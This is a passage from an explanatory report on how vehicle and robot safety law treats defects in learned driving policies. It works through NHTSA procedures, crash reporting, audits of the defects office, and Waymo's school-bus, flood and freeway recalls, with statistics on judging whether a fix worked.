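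The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failed wheels. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have raised the total to 1,503. These two totals represent 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 540 of the wheels, respectively. The court considered the number of failures clearly significant, but sent the case back for trial because some trucks had carried so much weight that GM might be able to prove extreme misuse.

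A footnote to the decision explained that a significant number of failures is any non-trivial number, and need not be a substantial percentage of the total. In non-binding guidance, NHTSA (2016) lists the main considerations as the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, the part's importance to safe operation, and the severity of the harm. NHTSA may also compare a vehicle with its peers, an issue that arose in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), when the government tried to make GM recall its X-cars over their brakes. The trial court repeated that a non-trivial number of failures shifts the burden of proof to the maker, but GM won.

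This test differs from a control chart, which compares a policy with its own past. If a policy has mishandled school buses at the same rate since its first release, a chart with that rate as its baseline will not signal, but the flaw can still be a defect. A chart might also detect a real increase in harsh braking that is too mild to endanger anyone.

### Forecasting the harm

A defect requires a recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk, which depends on what is likely to happen in the future. A simple version of the risk analysis is

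expected injuries = failures per encounter × future encounters × chance of injury per failure

The invented fleet described earlier meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passes 20 of them, which adds up to 720 illegal passes over a 36-week school year. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, the fleet will injure a child about once every 14 years.

A maker might consider that risk negligible. GM made a similar argument in 1977 about a carburetor that could cause engine fires, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it, applying the "commonsense" approach from the Wheels case. According to NHTSA's guidance, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable for a defect that was admitted and clearly dangerous. NHTSA also considers some defects, including those that make a vehicle lose control or catch fire, safety-related no matter how few injuries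 they are likely to cause.

NHTSA's guidance treats software as vehicle equipment. If engineers know why a program creates a hazard, NHTSA considers the program defective even if it has never failed on the road. So a maker that reproduces a dangerous failure in simulation and finds its cause may have a duty to act before the failure happens on the road. But a hazard found in an unrealistic simulator may not exist outside it, and NHTSA doesn't say how much evidence is needed to show that the hazard is real.

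### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation handles these cases. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, describes how a case proceeds:

1. **Screening.** Staff review complaints from owners, reports from makers, news stories and other sources.
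2. **Issue review.** They place the problem on a matrix of frequency and severity, and give it a priority score. A weekly meeting discusses it, and the office's director decides whether to investigate.
3. **Preliminary evaluation.** Investigators send the maker a letter demanding records and analyse the reply. The target is 120 days.
4. **Engineering analysis.** If the case merits more work, they inspect and test vehicles, survey owners and request further data. The target is 365 days.
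5. **Recall.** If the office finds a defect and the maker won't act, a review panel examines the case and NHTSA may send a letter requesting a recall. After that it can make a formal decision and order one.

A maker that defies the order can force the government to prove the defect in court from the beginning. Few cases get that far. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, opened 88 investigations and oversaw 966 recalls. Makers often start a recall after talking with the office, before it opens an investigation.

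The office opens a recall query through the same process as a preliminary evaluation. It opened one into Waymo's school-bus remedy in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

### Early-warning reports

NHTSA's early-warning system was a response to the Firestone tyre failures of the 1990s. Treads separated from tyres at speed, and many of the vehicles, often Ford Explorers, rolled over. A researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 such failures in 1998, but the agency didn't open an investigation until May 2000. Later that year, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which led NHTSA to require regular reports from manufacturers.

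Makers notify NHTSA of claims that a vehicle caused a death or injury. Larger car makers also submit counts of complaints, property-damage claims, warranty claims and dealer reports, and the number of vehicles they built. NHTSA can therefore calculate claims per vehicle, much as a maker does with warranty data, but not claims per mile.

These reports are of little use for driverless taxis. The reports arrive only quarterly, depend on somebody making a claim or alleging a defect, and don't identify vehicles with automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A company that operates such vehicles but doesn't manufacture them may not have to report at all. Before 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation from news media, the police or companies that volunteered the information, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for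 Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

### The Standing General Order

In 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. It covers 106 makers and operators, including companies whose cars have driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. The version in force since June 2025 has these rules for driverless systems, provided the system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash:

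| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle that needed towing, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A less serious crash with expected property damage above $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| A crash with less damage, if the driverless car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |
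| A near miss or a traffic violation without a crash | No report required |

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. After a public consultation, it decided in May 2026 to keep its crash-reporting requirements and said it planned to turn the order that imposes them into a permanent regulation, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It rejected proposals to include near misses because doing so would increase the reporting burden.

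Under the order, a company can ask NHTSA to keep the software version, the crash description and the system's operating conditions confidential. Consumer Reports (2026) objects mainly to the hidden descriptions, but hiding the version also prevents outsiders from comparing releases.

The other weakness is the lack of exposure data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, complains that the crash data aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for reviewing individual crashes and acknowledges that it isn't designed for normalised data.

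A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes of Fords that were using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its vehicles to look for reportable crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which already includes information from any source. This problem should be smaller for robotaxis because their operators monitor them closely, but an operator may still miss a slight collision.

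NHTSA is planning another rule, on how to assess automated driving, that may lead to better rates. The Office of Management and Budget lists the rule as including metrics to predict and track safety outcomes, but doesn't name the metrics.

### What "100% with defect" means

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to file a recall report with NHTSA. The report gives the number of units, the estimated percentage of them that have the defect, the risk, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. The form has no field for miles driven, encounters, or the failure rate.

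In its 2026 construction-zone recall, Waymo told NHTSA that all 3,871 recalled driving systems had the defect. The filing lists 13 events (one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May) and mentions others without counting them. The listed events involved at most about 0.3% of the cars.

The two figures measure different things. In a hypothetical example, one maker sells 10,000 cars, 100 of which have a cracked bolt that will break within a year. Another has 10,000 robots that all run the same policy, which fails in one of every 1,000 difficult situations. Each robot faces ten such situations a year.

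| | Cracked bolts | Faulty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the defect | 1% | 100% |
| Failures in the first year | 100 | About 100 |
| Failures in the second year if nobody acts | 0 | About 100 |
| Remedy | Inspect every car and replace 100 bolts | Update every robot |

In the first year, the two fleets have about the same number of failures. By the second year, every weak bolt has broken, but every robot with the flawed policy is still as likely to fail as before. A figure of 100% is reasonable for the policy, since each robot has the flawed software and needs the remedy. But the figure doesn't measure how dangerous the flaw is. The form would show 100% both for a policy that failed in every construction zone and for one that failed in one in a million.

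Exposure did affect which vehicles Waymo recalled. The company left out cars that couldn't drive on freeways without a human, because they would never encounter the situation in which the policy failed.

### The behaviour, the release or the rate

Waymo's filing describes the defect as a behaviour: the car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. In the description, Waymo says the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or may have failed to recognise the zone. Waymo left the separate field for the cause blank.

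Defining a defect by behaviour fits the Wheels decision, which allows a finding based on performance alone. It also lets a regulator follow the problem from one release to the next. But a learned policy may never be entirely free of a given behaviour. If any illegal pass of a school bus proves a defect, every release will probably be defective, even one that passes a bus illegally once in a million encounters.

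Defining the defect as the software release is more precise because it identifies the software the maker has to replace and the robots that need the replacement. However, the next release may contain the same flaw. The failure may also depend on a particular map or a wrong answer from remote staff, in which case the release is only part of the defect.

Regulators can use a failure rate to distinguish a serious flaw from a trivial one, and could compare it with the rate before an update or at another company. But the law sets no threshold rate for a defect. The Wheels court accepted evidence of failures in a small fraction of the wheels, and NHTSA gives less weight to a low failure rate when the possible harm is severe. Calculating a rate also requires exposure data that the maker holds, and the rate can fall just because the fleet moves to easier streets.

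The most workable approach uses the behaviour to describe the defect, the rate and severity to decide whether it requires a recall, and the release to determine which robots the recall covers. Under this approach, a recall report should include the number of failures per relevant encounter, with an uncertainty interval, although NHTSA's form doesn't require it.

The exception for extreme misuse is also hard to apply to a policy. The nearest counterpart to an overloaded truck might be a work crew that places its cones badly, but crews do this regularly, so a maker would probably struggle to call it unforeseeable. The maker would have a better defence if somebody had deliberately painted over a camera.

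### Whether a safer fleet can still be defective

NHTSA can find a defect in Waymo's cars even though they have a low rate of injury-causing crashes, because the law deals with particular flaws. A car with excellent brakes still needs a recall if its ignition switch can turn off the engine unexpectedly.

This approach makes sense because a low average can hide a high risk to a few people, such as children getting off a school bus, who gain little from fewer collisions elsewhere. The maker can also often fix the software without losing the benefits of the rest of the system. Waymo owns all the cars in its construction-zone recall, so it didn't have to notify owners or wait for them to visit a dealer.

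The case against calling such a pattern a defect depends on the word "unreasonable". The Wheels court said Congress intended a balance between safety benefits and economic cost, and that makers need not build vehicles that never fail. If driverless cars pass stopped school buses less often per encounter than human drivers do, replacing human drivers with them reduces the danger to children even before the maker fixes the flaw. Regulators might also treat every imperfect behaviour as a defect. Makers would then always have recalls open, and the public might stop paying attention to serious ones.

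Taking a safer fleet off the road can also cause harm. Suppose a fleet drives 16 million miles in four weeks and has one injury crash per million miles, while human drivers have five. Suppose also that a flaw causes 5% of the fleet's injury crashes. If the fleet keeps driving, the expected number of injury crashes is 16, including 0.8 caused by the flaw. If the maker parks the fleet for those four weeks and passengers travel the same distance with human drivers, the expected number of injury crashes is 80.

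This calculation is a strong argument against parking the fleet but a weak one against calling the flaw a defect, because the maker could keep the cars running, avoid the roads where the flaw matters, and install an update within days. The fleet's overall safety is more relevant to the choice of remedy than to whether a defect exists. Even for choosing a remedy, it is an incomplete guide, because a fleet with few ordinary crashes could still have a flaw that might kill several people at once, and its past crash rate would not reveal this.

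### What prompts an investigation

Regulators need much less evidence to open an investigation than to prove a defect. NHTSA opened PE25013, its preliminary evaluation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses, on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped at first, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. The car did not hit anyone or anything, so Waymo had no duty to report the event under the Standing General Order.

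NHTSA considered how far Waymo's fleet had driven when judging whether the incident was isolated. The cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, but it didn't calculate how many. If the media report one such incident in ten, a single report suggests about ten incidents, although the 95% Poisson interval extends to 56.

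NHTSA was right that the problem was wider. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the director of NHTSA's defects office. Topka asked whether Waymo had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. A manufacturer must recall a product with a safety defect even if it corrects the defect in a routine update.

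The second case, PE26001, began with a report that a Waymo car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA opened the investigation five days after the crash. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation will examine the car's speed, what the car did after the impact, and whether it used "appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby.

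Investigators have to answer that question by comparing the car's actions with a standard of careful driving, which the maker and NHTSA may define differently. They can't answer it from a failure rate, because one crash is compatible with a wide range of rates, and even a careful driver might have hit the child.

NHTSA can also pressure several companies at once without proving a defect at any of them. In July 2026, its head told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Popa (2026) reports in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that NHTSA wanted solutions by the end of the month.

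Severity and publicity therefore matter at least as much as frequency. This makes sense for an agency without reliable failure rates, since one well-documented event can reveal a flaw that every car shares. But it also makes a failure in a large city, where there are many cameras and reporters, more likely to start an investigation than the same failure in a warehouse district at night.

### Audits of the defects office

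Auditors have criticised NHTSA's defects office for years. After GM's ignition-switch recalls, a 2015 audit found problems with the office's data analysis, staff size and training, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). The DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) later found that NHTSA's weak checks on information from manufacturers had hindered its oversight of recalls.

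The 2023 audit found that 26 of 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed their timeliness targets, as did 7 of 8 from 2021.

| Type of investigation | Target | Average time open, 2018–2019 sample | Average time open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 days | None in sample |

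The 2021 figures look better, but that may be partly because the investigations were more recent. Half were still open when the auditors counted them, and none could have lasted as long as the oldest cases in the earlier sample. Warranty analysts face the same problem when they estimate reporting delays from recent claims.

A maker that updates its software every month would issue about 20 releases during a 617-day investigation. By the end, the software that caused the original failures would have been replaced, and NHTSA would need new data to find out whether the flaw remained.

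The main investigating and support divisions grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the office opened about 17 preliminary evaluations and 4 engineering analyses a year, slightly fewer than before. Staff blamed this on a surge in correspondence, slow internal approval and extensions for manufacturers. The auditors also found that 41% of the office's records of potential defects had no priority score, including some about fires and fuel leaks. Without those scores, it is hard to tell whether investigators are working on the most dangerous problems first.

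NHTSA replied that the length of an investigation is a poor measure of safety, because the agency presses makers to act before and during the investigation and sometimes keeps a case open to monitor a recall. The large number of recalls without an investigation supports this. However, the argument is weaker when the maker disputes that there is a problem, because NHTSA then needs a completed investigation to force a recall.

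The audit predates the recent growth of driverless fleets. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that the department still had difficulty assessing the safety effects of automated vehicles, and suggested using the Standing General Order data to build risk models. Such models would need mileage data from another source.

### Robots outside road traffic

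NHTSA has no authority over factory robot arms or household humanoids. In the United States, the rules for these robots depend on where they work and who uses them. The EU has separate laws for machinery, consumer products and AI, and more than one may apply to the same robot.

| Rule | Who reports, and when | Exposure data |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer products | Makers, importers and sellers, within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard | Number of units, but not hours of use |
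| US medical devices | Makers, usually within 30 days of learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | None in the individual report |
| US workplaces | Employers, within 8 hours of a death and 24 hours of a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Hours worked by employees, in a yearly summary |
| EU product safety, since 13 December 2024 | Makers, without undue delay after learning of a serious accident | Number of dangerous products still on the market, if known |
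| EU machinery, from 20 January 2027 | Makers, immediately if a machine presents a risk | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers, within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or 10 days for a death | Performance data, but no specified measure of use |

US consumer law is the closest to vehicle law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk. A home robot's policy could therefore lead to a recall after a few serious injuries, even if the maker doesn't know how many tasks the robots have performed. A company may take up to ten working days to investigate whether it must report a problem.

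Oversight of warehouse robots is weaker. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. If robots running the same policy injure workers at ten companies, each employer reports its own cases, and the robots' maker has no general federal duty to combine them or recall the policy.

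OSHA's yearly summaries measure exposure in hours of human work, which is the wrong measure for monitoring a robot policy. Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and they injure four workers in 200,000 hours of human work. The warehouse then doubles its robots while the staff work the same hours, and injuries rise to eight. The injury rate per hour of human work has doubled, although the rate per robot hasn't changed.

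The EU's new machinery regulation will help trace failures to their causes. When software performs a safety function, the machine must keep for five years a log of the software versions installed after sale. Some software-based safety systems must also keep data about their safety decisions for one year. Authorities can demand these records to check compliance. These requirements don't cover a policy that only picks parcels while a separate conventional system stops the arm near people.

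The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. The systems must also record events automatically, so a provider could probably calculate exposure from its logs, but the act doesn't require providers to report a failure rate. The requirements for high-risk systems take effect on two dates, the first for uses listed in the act and the second for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers postponed both dates in July 2026.

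EU medical-device law goes further by requiring makers of higher-risk devices to report regularly on sales volume, the estimated population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. Makers must also report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents, and specify in advance how they will detect such an increase and over what period. This second rule comes close to requiring the maker of a surgical robot with a learned policy to run a control chart.

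## Recalling a policy and checking that the fix worked

A robot maker can recall a faulty policy without bringing the robots in, by changing the software they run or restricting where they may go, sometimes within a day. This is much faster than recalling a faulty car pump, which requires owners to drive to a dealer so a mechanic can replace it. But the robot maker's fix is harder to check. A mechanic can see that a new pump is in place and working, while the robot maker can see only that the new software is in place and has to infer from later failures whether it works.

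### Five kinds of remedy

| Remedy | What the maker does | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Reinstalls an earlier release | Fast, and the earlier release has a record in service | Brings back faults that later releases fixed |
| Patch | Changes a small part of the software | Fast, and leaves most behaviour alone | Covers only the mechanism that engineers know about |
| Retraining | Trains the network again with new data or a new reward | Can correct what the policy learned | Can change unrelated behaviour, and takes longer to test |
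| Operating limit | Keeps robots away from the places, hours or weather in which they fail | Works before anyone knows the cause | Fails if the maker can't predict where the situation will arise |
| Withdrawal | Parks the robots | Stops every failure | Ends the service, and its users may turn to something more dangerous |

Rolling back to an earlier release helps only if that release doesn't have the flaw. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered driving systems produced since March 2022, so there may have been no earlier release without the flaw. An old release may also be incompatible with newer maps or sensors.

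A patch can be an ordinary rule that overrides the network, such as "stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights on". Engineers can read and test such a rule, but it does nothing if the car fails to recognise the bus. Retraining the network could improve recognition but might make the car worse at something else.

An operating limit reduces how often the policy meets a hazard but doesn't change the policy. Suppose a fleet meets 100 flooded roads a month and drives into one of them. If a limit keeps the cars away from 95 of those roads, the maker should expect one such failure every 20 months. The policy still fails on 1% of the flooded roads it meets, so if the maker lifts the limit without fixing the policy, failures will return to about one a month. The limit also removes most of the encounters the maker would need to test a fix.

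Withdrawal is rare, but Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, stopped operating its driverless fleet in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It never resumed driverless commercial service.

### Fast and slow rollouts

An update can introduce a new fault to every robot at once. Suppose an existing fault causes 10 failures a week across a fleet. Engineers have a fix, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a new fault, which would cause 400 failures a week across the fleet and take a week to notice. If they update every robot immediately, the expected number of new failures in the first week is 5% of 400, or 20. If they update only 5% of the fleet that week, the expected number falls to 1, but the old fault causes another 9.5 failures on the robots still waiting. The slow rollout is better, with 10.5 expected failures instead of 20.

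If the old fault caused 30 failures a week, the slow rollout would lead to 29.5 failures, and the fast rollout would be better. The comparison also assumes that all failures are equally serious.

Trying an update on a few robots first gives little protection against rare faults. If a new fault would cause four failures a week across the whole fleet, a trial on 5% of the robots has only an 18% chance of producing at least one failure in its first week.

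### The school-bus recall

A software update caused Waymo's school-bus fault. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include city buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

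| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | A car receives the first of 12 citations that Waymo later links to the fault |
| October | Engineers examine a rise in the rate of such events and find the mechanism |
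| 17 October | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 driving systems |

Waymo's monitoring found the event of 22 September without a citation, about a week after the broad deployment, but the company connected it to the fault only later. An increase in the failure rate then led engineers to the cause, as a control chart is meant to do. Waymo updated the last car about nine weeks after the broad deployment. It knew of no collisions related to the fault.

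The fault arose from the interaction of two parts of the software that may each have worked as intended. More accurate predictions from one part could still have produced it, because the other part used them to decide when to move. Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the predictions would have missed it. To find it, they would have had to run the whole system through repeated encounters with stopped school buses.

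Every affected car had had the fix for more than three weeks by the time Waymo filed the recall, but the filing still gave NHTSA a formal remedy to check. The routine follow-up is less informative. For a later Waymo recall, NHTSA required eight quarterly and three annual status reports. Such reports mainly track how many units have received the remedy, which is useful when owners have to visit a dealer, but Waymo had already updated every car.

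### Other ways to pass a school bus

The recall addressed one cause of illegal passes, but some may have had other causes. Topka's email of 24 November mentioned 19 incidents in Austin alone, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The counts aren't quite comparable, because a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

The school district said five incidents happened in November after Waymo told it about software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, because the rollout took until 17 November. To find out, an investigator would need to know which software release each car was running when it passed the bus.

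The Austin event in which a remote agent wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals happened on 12 January 2026, well after the November patch. The patch could have worked perfectly without preventing this error. To prevent it, Waymo would also have had to change how its cars ask such questions or how its agents answer them.

Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Axios reports that Waymo believes its update made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. The districts' bus cameras could help test that claim if someone counted the Waymo cars and the other vehicles that met each stopped bus, and how many of each passed it.

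### What "most incidents came after the fix" implies

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own fleet. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025 but keeps the totals confidential.

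That sounds like proof that the fix failed, but the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. As an illustration, suppose the faulty release was in wide use for 9 school weeks before the fix, and NHTSA counted incidents for 27 school weeks afterwards. If the cars met equally many stopped buses each week and the failure rate didn't change, 27/36, or 75%, of the incidents would fall after the fix. More generally, if the fix multiplied the failure rate by r, the expected share after it is

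rE₂ / (E₁ + rE₂)

where E₁ is the exposure before the fix and E₂ the exposure after it.

| Effect of the fix on the failure rate | Share of incidents after it, equal weekly exposure | Share after it, if weekly exposure doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 86% |
| Halved | 60% | 75% |
| Cut by two-thirds | 50% | 67% |
| Cut by 80% | 38% | 55% |
| Cut by 95% | 13% | 23% |

If weekly exposure stayed the same, one would expect most incidents to come after any fix that cut the rate by less than two-thirds. The last column matters because Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled from the figure that NHTSA gave in October 2025. If encounters with school buses doubled too, most incidents would probably come after the fix even if it removed 80% of the failures.

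NHTSA may also have found a larger share of the later incidents, because by then it was asking Waymo for records and school districts were watching for the cars. Its statement is therefore weak evidence that the fix made no difference. It is still good evidence that the fix didn't end the behaviour, which is enough to justify the query when the safety of children getting off a bus is at stake.

### Comparing two failure rates

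A proper comparison needs four numbers, which are the failures and the exposure before the fix and after it. If there were x₁ failures in exposure E₁ and x₂ in E₂, the estimated effect is

r = (x₂/E₂) / (x₁/E₁)

Suppose a fleet encounters 2,000 stopped buses a week. It illegally passed 12 of the 18,000 buses it encountered before a fix and 18 of the 54,000 it encountered after. The rate of illegal passes fell from 6.7 to 3.3 per 10,000 encounters, so r is 0.5, even though 60% of the passes came after the fix.

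To see how much chance could affect this, the analyst treats the 30 passes as 30 draws, as in a staged release. If the fix did nothing, each pass has a 75% chance of falling after it, and the chance of 18 or fewer doing so is 5%. For a confidence interval, the analyst finds the range of shares that is consistent with 18 out of 30, which is 41–77%, and converts each end with

r = share/(1 − share) × E₁/E₂

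The 95% interval for r runs from 0.23 to 1.14, so the fix may have removed three-quarters of the failures or none. Even 30 incidents with known exposure are too few to show whether the fix worked.

Austin's public counts allow a rough version of this test. The district had documented 19 incidents by late November 2025 and 23 by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its investigation, according to Education Week (2026). If there were about 13 school weeks before the first count and 6 between the two, the rate fell from about 1.5 incidents a week to 0.7. But even with no improvement, four or fewer of the 23 incidents would fall in the later period about 10% of the time, and the 95% interval for r runs from 0.11 to 1.4. The calculation also doesn't adjust for changes in the number of cars in Austin, and the first period includes some weeks before the faulty release was in wide use.

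A before-and-after comparison can also make a useless fix look good. If a maker acts because of an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better anyway. The maker can correct for this by leaving out the weeks that triggered the alarm, or by comparing updated robots with those still waiting during the rollout. Waymo's 12-day rollout would have been too short for that second comparison using citations alone, because 12 citations in nine weeks is about two in 12 days.

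### How much exposure confirms a fix

If no failures occur after a fix, the rule of three sets the 95% upper limit on the expected number of failures over that period at about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate has fallen by at least 90%, the robots therefore need to run without failure for long enough that the old rate would have produced 30 failures, since 3 is 10% of 30. The weeks in the table assume 12 failures in the nine weeks before the fix and the same exposure each week.

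| Reduction to confirm | Failures expected at the old rate, if none occur | School weeks needed | Failures expected at the old rate, if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 22.5 | 47 |
| 99% | 300 | 225 | 474 |

A US school year has about 36 weeks, so confirming a 99% reduction would take more than six years, and the software would have changed many times by then. The old failure rate is also uncertain because it was estimated from 12 failures, and allowing for that raises the 22.5 weeks to 25.5.

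A good fix can easily fail this test. If it removes 95% of the failures, the cars should still average 1.5 failures over the exposure needed to confirm a 90% reduction, and the chance of having none is only 22%. To have a good chance of passing, the maker has to plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

Waymo has more data than this example suggests. Its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to a company statement cited by Education Week, and its logs include passes that led to no citation. Waymo could also test the fix by replaying past encounters in a simulator. If the old software repeated the mistake in 200 of 1,000 replays and the patched software in none, Waymo could conclude within a day that it had fixed that failure mechanism, at least in the simulator. It would still need road data to learn whether other mechanisms remained.

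### Waymo's "no citations since March"

In response to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. If citation practices stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the fix worked. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November 2026, and at the old rate of 12 citations in nine weeks, the cars would have received about 27. With equal weekly exposure, the upper 95% limit for r is 0.13, which means a reduction of at least 87%.

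But police might stop writing tickets that seem to have no effect, and citations can be late or missing. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, which documented 19 incidents. NHTSA would therefore learn more from the cars' records and the bus cameras than from citations.

NHTSA's statement and Waymo's can both be true. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the fix, 30 between the fix and the end of March, and none since. Then 60% came after the fix, but the current software might still be much safer than the software of November 2025. Grouping all incidents after 17 November together would hide that improvement. Investigators should divide the later period by software release, because the original remedy may have been inadequate even if a later update solved the problem.

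At its 120-day target, NHTSA would finish the query in early March 2027, although its past recall queries have usually taken much longer.

### Flooded roads

Waymo used an operating limit in its flood recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 driving systems.

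Waymo acted on a single event, which made sense because a car can lose control in deep water and the limit had few drawbacks. It called the limit an interim remedy while developing a final one. NHTSA responded that Waymo had not yet described the recall remedy and had to file an amended report.

Waymo can test this limit by counting how often its cars still reach flooded higher-speed roads, whether or not they drive into the water. Such encounters should be much more common than failures, so Waymo needs less driving to see whether the limit works. It should also count how often it closes roads that turn out to be dry, because staff will be tempted to loosen a limit that keeps interrupting the service needlessly. Neither count measures whether the cars have become better at stopping for water.

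### Closed freeway lanes, in June and again in November

The freeway recalls show that successive remedies can each leave part of a problem unsolved. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of such closures. It imposed the restriction again in May, after the seven incursions in the San Francisco Bay Area.

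The software update in June was broader. With it, the car recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed down when it might be in one. The NHTSA filing also describes better advance information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the rollout began. That is too short a time for driving to confirm much about a rare failure, so Waymo must have relied largely on other evidence.

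Rivers reports that closed-lane incidents then recurred, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The first came 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. If there really were no incidents in those 14 weeks, a maker checking the fix in September could have found a clean record and wrongly expected the fix to hold through the autumn. Road crews may have set up different kinds of closures by then, or a later release may have weakened the fix.

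The June filing listed 13 events and the November filing listed 11. Comparing the rates requires the number of closures that the cars encountered in each period, so the counts alone don't show that the rate fell by 15%. Several cars also entered the same closure together, so there were fewer independent incidents than events.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November without waiting for such a comparison. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV noted that the Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars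 barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

Waymo then stopped its freeway service in its other markets too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers the two recalls it filed on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy for that problem at the end of the month. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed with an update before filing.

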